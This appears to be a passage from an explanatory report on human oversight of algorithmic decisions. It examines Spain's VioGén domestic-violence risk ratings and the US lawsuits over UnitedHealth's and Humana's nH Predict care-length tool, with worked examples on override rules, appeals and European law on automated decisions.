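After the system gives its rating, the officer may raise it because of signs the form does not cover. Suppose the officer saw the man waiting outside the police station, and no indicator fits this. The officer can then change "low" to "medium", and the woman gets the extra protection immediately.

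Officers therefore supply information twice, first in their answers and then in the correction. The answers can raise or lower the rating, and they depend heavily on the officer's judgement. For example, an officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is "exaggerated". Two policewomen told Martínez Garay that almost every indicator required this kind of judgement.

Officers can raise a risk rating but not lower it, even though they officially make the final decision. They can, however, close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they see no conditions that could lead to another attack. They can also close a case at any risk level if, for instance, the man is in prison or has died.

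Judges decide separately on restraining orders and detention before trial, and can depart from the rating in either direction. Nine judges in the Valencia region said they looked at the rating but did not consider it binding.

### The 2025 revision

A revised system, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. It kept the existing ban on lowering ratings but changed several other rules. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad abolished one of the old system's five levels, "no appreciable risk", because some women with that rating were later attacked, some of them seriously. Cases at that level now count as low risk.

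The revision also made some cases harder to close. For example, if a case has been rated medium or higher in the past three months, officers must normally supervise it for at least three more months before closing it.

VioGén 2 does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change with use. If officers keep raising ratings because of a new kind of threat, the formula will not include that threat until experts revise the system. In demand planning, by contrast, integrative judgement learning updates its weights after each period.

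### Accuracy and deaths after low ratings

People who helped develop VioGén have published most of the research on its accuracy. Martínez Garay summarises two studies by López-Ossorio and others, both of which examined versions older than VioGén 2.

| | 2016 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 407 | 7,147 |
| Follow-up | 3 months | About 10 months |
| Ratings counted as "at risk" | Low or higher | Medium or higher |
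| Women who made a new complaint | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| Share of these women rated at risk | 85% | 79% |
| Share of other women not rated at risk | 54% | 35% |
| New complaints among women rated at risk | 9% | 17% |
| New complaints among women not rated at risk | 1.4% | 9% |

The system's designers accept many false alarms so that it misses few women in danger. Some apparent false alarms may be cases where police protection prevented an attack.

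In the 2019 study, researchers tried to measure this effect using 194 women whom the system had rated at some risk but whose cases police had closed without giving them protection. Their repeat rate was 38.7%, compared with 13.6% among women who had protection. But the researchers chose cases that police had reopened after a new complaint, so the group would have had a high repeat rate even if protection made no difference.

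Between 2015 and 2021, partners or ex-partners killed 362 women in Spain, 84 of whom had previously reported violence. Most of the murdered women whom police had assessed were rated at low or no appreciable risk. Most women who are assessed get one of these ratings, so this does not by itself show that the ratings are useless. Even if women rated medium or higher were three times as likely to be killed, about 69% of the deaths would still be among the 87% with lower ratings.

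After public alarm about such deaths, the ministry added a second formula in 2019 to detect the risk of very serious or lethal violence. It uses 13 of the 35 indicators and can automatically raise a low rating to medium or high. In the past cases used to develop it, the formula flagged 81% to 84% of the killings and correctly left about 60% of the other cases unflagged.

Killings are so rare that even this accuracy would produce thousands of false alarms. About 70,000 cases were active in 2021, and about 12 women a year were killed after making a complaint. If the formula were equally accurate for all active cases, it would flag about 28,000 of them, including about 10 that would end in a killing. Martínez Garay therefore advises caution in blaming VioGén for failing to predict individual deaths.

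### The ministry's replies to outside audits

Martínez Garay found signs that VioGén may underrate the danger to women born outside Spain. Relative to population, these women were 1.9 times as likely as Spanish-born women to have a rating of medium or higher between 2015 and 2021, but 5.2 times as likely to be killed after making a complaint.

The ministry replied that foreign-born women report more violence at first but less repeat violence. In a sample of 32,466 cases from 2019, police recorded repeat violence against 9% of foreign-born women and 18% of Spanish-born women. The formula therefore gives no weight to a woman's origin.

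Some of this difference may arise because foreign-born women are less willing to go back to the police. Those without residence papers may fear deportation, for example. Counts of killings avoid this problem, but they are small, with 41 foreign-born and 43 Spanish-born women killed over the seven years.

For another audit, the organisation Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and 80% described problems answering the questions. A woman who has just been attacked may be too frightened or ashamed to give a full account. The officer then has less information both for filling in the form and for any correction to the score.

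Both audits called for independent scrutiny. Ministry staff said VioGén was already transparent because they had published their results in peer-reviewed journals. Martínez Garay answered that outsiders also need the data to check those results.

### Why officers may not lower a rating

The ban makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than giving someone unnecessary protection. Suppose the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 1. The table compares the average harm from lowering a rating with the average harm from leaving it unchanged, in cases where an officer wants to lower it.

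| How often the officer is right | Cost of lowering | Cost of leaving | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.80 | Helps |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 | Helps slightly |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 | Hurts |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.99 | Hurts |

The two harms are equal when the officer is right 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. The same comparison explains why officers are allowed to raise a rating. Raising it is worthwhile if the woman has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in danger, so officers can be wrong about most of the ratings they raise and still do more good than harm.

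In the 2019 study, 17% of the women rated medium or higher made a new complaint. An officer who lowered these ratings at random would therefore seem to be right 83% of the time. But to do better than the ban on lowering ratings, officers would need information that identified women whose risk was below 9%.

The ban also guards against officers' self-interest. A lower rating means less work for the police, so a busy officer might lower one to save time, like the social worker who found investigations burdensome.

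But the best rule depends on what a rating leads to. Martínez Garay notes that the police measures barely restrict the rights of the accused man. If courts used the ratings automatically to order detention, false alarms would do far more harm and the case for the ban on lowering them would be weaker.

Unnecessary protection can also take officers away from women in greater danger. In 2022, VioGén had 2,839 officers protecting more than 73,000 women, or about 26 women each. If the harm from unnecessary protection is counted as 2 instead of 1, lowering scores is worthwhile when officers are right more than 83% of the time. A ban on lowering scores could therefore do harm in overstretched units, even if it helps in well-staffed ones.

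### What the ban loses

Officers can be nearly always right in one group of cases even when their average accuracy is lower. Suppose they want to lower 100 ratings. In 50 of these cases they have strong evidence and are right 49 times. In the other 50 they have only an impression and are right 41 times.

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Officers may lower all 100 ratings | 100 |
| Officers may lower none | 90 |
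| Officers may lower only the 50 with strong evidence | 51 |

Officers are right 90% of the time overall, so banning them from lowering ratings is slightly better than letting them do so freely. But a rule that allowed lower ratings when the evidence was strong would cut the harm by almost half. VioGén does this for a few facts, such as the man's imprisonment. The ministry could add more facts, or let a second officer approve a lower rating.

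The ministry could test officers' accuracy by asking them to record when they would have lowered a rating, without changing the rating or the woman's protection. The test would overstate their accuracy, because protection might prevent some attacks they had failed to foresee. If they still seemed to be right less than 91% of the time, the ban on lowering ratings would be justified, but a higher figure would not show whether it was.

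Reviews by forensic doctors suggest that better information sometimes points to a lower rating. Judges can ask a doctor to reassess a case using the same form. In 117 reviews between March 2021 and March 2022, the doctor's rating was the same as the police's in 53 cases, higher in 40 and lower in 24. Doctors can interview the accused man and are better at recognising mental disorders, and the woman may be calmer by the time of the review. But judges tend to request reviews in difficult cases, so police ratings may be too high less often in other cases. There is also no evidence that the doctors' lower ratings were right.

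The ban on lowering ratings may also encourage officers to change their answers. Within a 72-hour limit, they can redo the first form as often as necessary before sending the final report to the court. This lets them add new facts, but an officer who thinks a rating is too high could also change a doubtful "yes" to "no". Surgeons who know how an algorithm weights their reports can exaggerate in a similar way. This is harder for officers because the weights are secret, and there is no evidence here that they do it.

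### Few corrections: nothing to add or too much trust

According to Martínez Garay, the ministry's public statistics give ratings by region, level and police force, but do not include how often officers raise them. That figure would be hard to interpret even if the ministry published it.

Officers might rarely raise a rating because their answers already contain most of what they know, leaving them little to add. They might also know more than their answers show but trust the displayed rating too much, or avoid raising it because they would then have to provide more protection.

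*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes studies of this kind of deference. In one, psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Those who saw a wrong recommendation from a machine-learning system did worse than those who saw no recommendation. In another, advice affected the quality of doctors' diagnoses whether the researchers labelled it as coming from AI or from a person. The doctors may have followed it because they had not yet formed their own opinion. Time pressure, or fear of being blamed for departing from a system, can also make people follow it more closely.

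Deferring to a score can also matter legally. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that credit scores from the German company SCHUFA were automated decisions. Bank employees formally made each loan decision, but Barot explains that they systematically relied on the score.

Spanish police could test for deference by having officers record their own rating before they see the system's. Researchers could then compare women with the same system rating, as Alur and colleagues compared patients with identical data. If the officers' ratings predicted new attacks among these women but officers rarely raised the system's rating, the officers would not be using useful information they had. The comparison would work best among women who also had the same final rating, because they would receive the same compulsory protection.

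### Caps, floors and ceilings

Under VioGén's rule, the final rating is the higher of the system's rating and the officer's, so the system's rating is a minimum. People can also set limits in advance and let an algorithm decide within them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* studies this arrangement, using a petrol station as an example. An algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager has set a ceiling of $5.00 because a nearby competitor charges $4.80, so the station charges $5.00.

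The final decision is min(A, H), where A is the algorithm's decision and H is the human ceiling. If H is a floor instead, the final decision is max(A, H). The next table uses invented prices to show when a $5.00 ceiling helps.

| Best price | Algorithm's price | Final price | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.90 | $5.10 | $5.00 | Halves the error, from 20 to 10 cents |
| $4.90 | $4.95 | $4.95 | None |
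| $5.08 | $5.10 | $5.00 | Raises the error from 2 to 8 cents |

A ceiling can do harm only if it is below the best price, and that harm continues as the algorithm gets more data. A ceiling above the best price has less and less to correct, because a good algorithm's price moves closer to the best one with more data. This helps explain the paper's main result that human limits usually add nothing when the algorithm approaches the best decision with more data and the limits do not improve.

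The paper proves that limits can still help in three situations, even with plenty of data:

- The algorithm lacks important knowledge, such as competitors' prices. If a competitor's price is close to the one that would prevail when both sides respond to each other as well as they can, matching it whenever the algorithm's price is higher can improve the decision.
- The algorithm uses the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for demand that actually follows a curve. A manager who simply remembers which past price earned the most can limit the damage.
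- The data contain errors. A human rule that depends little on individual records can stop the algorithm from following them.

These are theoretical results about simple pricing and prediction models, and the paper does not test VioGén. But police data could have similar problems, for example if a frightened woman leaves out an earlier attack. VioGén already has one safeguard that people set in advance. Officers must wait at least seven days before first reassessing a medium- or high-rated case that the system flags as potentially lethal. This prevents the rating from falling sharply when the woman may be in most danger.

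An organisation can also limit the size of a correction. Suppose a hospital lets surgeons change the forecast length of an operation by no more than 15 minutes. A surgeon who shortens forecasts to fit more operations into the day can then distort the schedule less, but one who finds scar tissue that will add 25 minutes can add only 15. In the demand-planning studies, large changes helped more than small ones, so a limit on size could block the most useful corrections. Ignoring very small changes might work better in demand planning.

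The best direction for a one-way rule also varies. A rule that allowed only downward changes would have suited the manufacturers studied by Fildes and colleagues, but at the car-parts retailer it would have let through many of the harmful overrides.

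## US nursing-home coverage: appeals as a source of information

A system can also decide a case first and use what people know only if someone objects. This happens in Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers provide government-funded health cover, mainly to people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, a patient may need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. The insurer decides whether to pay for this care and when to stop paying, and patients who disagree can appeal.

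The two largest insurers in the programme, UnitedHealth and Humana, face lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need such care. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

### What nH Predict estimates

According to a 2023 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, nH Predict uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to compare a patient with similar people in a database of about six million. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, which include the length of stay, the amount of therapy, the help needed afterwards and the risk of returning to hospital.

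The people around a patient may know things the tool does not. Suppose the tool estimates a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip who lives with her husband. Her therapist has noticed that she panics on stairs, and her daughter knows that the husband has become too forgetful to look after her. Both facts suggest that she needs to stay longer. The tool's data may show only that she lives with someone, which would suggest a shorter stay.

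### What the plaintiffs allege and the companies deny

The plaintiffs say that insurers used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care, and that staff had little freedom to depart from its estimates. STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If so, staff had much less room to correct the estimate than Spanish police have with their risk scores.

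UnitedHealth denies this. In its account, care coordinators, often nurses or physical therapists, use the estimate to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs care. They can approve more care but cannot refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. Humana likewise says in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that its doctors make every decision to deny this care.

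Even if the companies are right, the estimate could affect coverage by influencing when patients are reviewed. A coordinator might review a patient around day 17 if the tool estimates 17 days, and around day 25 if it estimates 25. Each review gives a medical director a chance to end coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement.

The two sides therefore disagree about who has the final say. The plaintiffs say that in practice the tool decides, and the companies say that the insurer's doctors decide. In both accounts, the therapist who treats the patient and the daughter who visits every day do not have the final say.

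### The lawsuits in late 2026

The case against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two breach-of-contract claims to continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which say that clinical staff and doctors make coverage decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used the nH Predict tool and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company did not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The court left open until a later stage whether nH Predict decides coverage.

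The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, so this comparison cannot show which caused the rise.

In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence that the plaintiffs said was more than a year late, and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone affected.

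In August 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed claims against Humana, including fraud and breach of contract, to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request class certification and scheduled written arguments on that request through April 2027. Neither court appears to have ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

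### How often appeals succeed

Insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means they must approve care before the patient receives it. The table combines figures from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, and *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). KFF's figures include partial as well as full denials and reversals.

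| Requests | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 (KFF) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| The same, requests handled by naviHealth (HHS OIG) | 14% | not reported | 97% |

The inspector general concluded that insurers had at first denied some patients care they needed, and that the high reversal rate raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. KFF adds that some reversals may happen because the first request lacked a document. Those patients still had to wait, but the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable given the information it had.

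None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict. The inspector general looked at whether patients could enter a facility, while the lawsuits mainly concern how long they could stay. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these requests. High denial rates are not evidence that an insurer used the tool, either. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, but UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

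### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials and 30 of them are wrong. Patients appeal 10 of the 100, and the insurer reverses 8. The reversal rate is 80%, but the error rate is 30%, and 22 wrong denials still stand.

The next table shows how many errors there could be with the same 10 appeals and 8 reversals if every appeal reaches the right answer.

| Wrong denials among the 100 | Corrected on appeal | Still standing |
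|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 60 | 8 | 52 |
| 98 | 8 | 90 |

If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong can be anything from *ar* to *ar* + (1 − *a*). For admissions to nursing facilities, *a* is 18% and *r* is 95%, so between 17% and 99% of denials could have been wrong. Appeals alone cannot narrow this range because they provide no information about the 82% of denials that patients did not appeal.

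The same problem affects the best-known number in the lawsuits, the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs allege for nH Predict (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). They base it on how often appeals succeed. In the Humana case, they allege that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that 90% of appeals succeed, according to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*. If both figures are correct, 20 of every 10,000 denials are appealed and 18 are found to be wrong, but the 9,980 that are not appealed remain unexamined.

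### Who appeals

The reversal rate also depends on who decides to appeal. Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal, and *c* the share of correctly denied patients who appeal. If appeals always reach the right answer, the reversal rate is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*).

In the example with 30 errors, *w* is 8/30 and *c* is 2/70, which gives a reversal rate of 80%. An insurer that makes only 5 errors in 100 denials would have almost the same rate if 80% of wrongly denied patients and 1% of correctly denied patients appealed.

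Making appeals harder can raise the reversal rate. Suppose winning is worth $4,000 to a patient, and appealing takes effort worth $200 if a relative can help. Appealing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%. For a very ill patient with no help, the effort might be worth $1,500, and the chance would have to be above 37.5%. If appealing took that much effort for every patient, there would be fewer appeals and a larger share would succeed, even though the insurer's first decisions would be no worse.

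This makes it hard to compare insurers. KFF found that patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, while the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. These differences could reflect how often each insurer makes mistakes, how much paperwork it requires or how easy it is to appeal.

Under Medicare's rules, patients already in a nursing facility must receive a notice at least two days before coverage ends, and to get a fast decision they must appeal by noon on the day before it ends. An independent reviewer then decides. UnitedHealth's memorandum says that only patients who appeal receive the detailed explanation for ending coverage. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they know the detailed reasons.

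Some patients appeal and still lose. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealth accepts that he had several appeals and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it disputes his estate's claim that he needed that care.

### Experts on appeal or routine review

In *How AI can learn from the law* (2023), Cohen, Babic and colleagues argue that organisations should often involve human experts only on appeal, instead of having them check every automated decision. This takes less of the experts' time and avoids adding their inconsistency to ordinary cases. It also lets affected people make their case, and they may bring facts that neither the system nor a routine reviewer would have seen. For example, a formula for allocating kidneys may treat distance from the donor sensibly for most patients,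 but an expert could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, who is so far from the mainland.

With appeals, the patient chooses whether to send a case to a person, whereas in fact-checking the system made that choice. This helps when the patient knows about a problem the system cannot detect, since a system that lacks the relevant fact may be wrong with high confidence. But it fails when the patient does not know the decision is wrong or is too ill to contest it.

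The next table multiplies the numbers in the earlier example by ten, so 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong. It assumes that routine reviewers see only the insurer's file and catch half the errors, while experts in the random check also speak to the patient's clinicians and family and catch every error.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 100 | 80 | 220 |
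| Routine review of every denial | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Appeals, plus a random check of 100 other denials | 200 | about 104 | about 196 |

Appeals correct far more errors per review, but routine review leaves fewer errors uncorrected. The random check corrects only about 24 more errors than appeals alone, but it lets the insurer estimate how many it is missing. If 24 of the 100 randomly checked denials were wrong, the insurer could estimate that about 220 of the 900 unappealed denials were wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 70.

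Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistants for people who find it hard to appeal, and fees or penalties for systems that attract too many weak appeals. Fees would make little sense for nursing-facility admissions, where 95% of appeals succeed, because they would mostly deter patients who are right. Cohen and colleagues also note that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of involving people, so the case for appeals rests mainly on reasoning and on comparisons with courts.

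An insurer that relied on appeals to correct its errors would also have a financial reason to make appealing difficult. Medicare pays it a fixed amount per member, as the Medicare Rights Center explains, so it saves money whenever a wrong denial stands.

Reviewers may also defer to the decision they are supposed to check. In two experiments on legal judgements, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people judged a case more accurately before they saw an incorrect AI assessment than after. To reduce this risk, an appeal reviewer could read the patient's new evidence and form a view before seeing the insurer's decision.

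### The US rule on individual circumstances

US rules require insurers to consider some of this knowledge before they deny care. Under a regulation that took effect in June 2023 and has applied to coverage since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. When they decide whether care is medically necessary, they must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable health professional must review any denial on medical grounds.

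In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare clarified that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the criteria for this level of care.

The therapist's observation about the stairs should therefore count in the first decision if it is in the notes. But the rule does not set how much weight a doctor's recommendation should get, and a reviewer can read the notes and still follow the estimate. The daughter's knowledge of her father's memory may not be in the notes.

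The UnitedHealth lawsuit will not directly test this rule. The named plaintiffs' coverage denials date from 2022 to March 2024, so most came before the rule applied. The court has also limited the case to whether the company broke the terms of its plan documents.

### The right to contest in European law

In the European Union, by contrast, Article 22 of the data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data, as an insurer's would, face stricter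 limits and normally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, because an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the system recommends. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that people may "rubber stamp" such decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to review them properly. Courts have since limited this loophole. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in some decisions to block drivers' accounts, so Article 22 applied. The SCHUFA ruling that December also applied Article 22 to credit scores when a lender draws strongly on them.

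A European court could therefore face the same factual question as the American courts, which is how much an insurer's doctors relied on a predicted discharge date. If they drew strongly on it, the prediction might count as the decision even though a doctor signed the denial. If they judged each patient independently, Article 22 would probably not apply.

People also need to know what the system used before they can say what it missed. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the company had used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. Trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing to explain, because a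 court or regulator can examine them and decide what the person may see. People who have this information can concentrate on what is missing, as surgeons can when they know which variables a model uses.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to say when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, but it keeps the right to contest. The UK has gone further, and since February 2026 its version of the law has allowed most significant automated decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can comment on the decision, obtain human intervention and contest it.

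### Whether the model learns from appeals

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the tool may make the same mistake for the next patient unless someone also changes it. Cohen and colleagues see one of the main benefits of appeals as their ability to reveal variables that the system lacks. For example, if many patients won their appeals because nobody at home could care for them, the insurer could add a question about this to its forms.

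There is no public evidence that insurers use successful appeals to retrain or correct nH Predict. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversees the tool, which may show whether anyone looks for patterns in successful appeals. Neither the US rule on individual circumstances nor the Article 22 right to contest a decision requires an organisation to change its model after a successful appeal.

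Retraining on appeals alone could also favour the patients who find it easiest to appeal. Suppose only half of the 100 denied patients have a relative to help them, and each group includes 15 wrong denials. If 7 of the 8 successful appeals come from patients with help, the insurer might conclude the tool is seven times as likely to be wrong about them as about the others. A model retrained on these corrections would approve more care for patients with help and continue to deny it to those without.

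The length of past stays can mislead a model too. Suppose a group of patients each needs 24 days, but the insurer stops paying for half of them after 16 days and they go home. The average recorded stay is then 20 days, so a model trained on these records would estimate 20 days for the next such patient instead of the 24 needed. Successful appeals would correct the records only for patients who managed to appeal. To correct the rest, the insurer would need to find out what happened to the patients who went home without appealing, for instance whether they soon returned to hospital.
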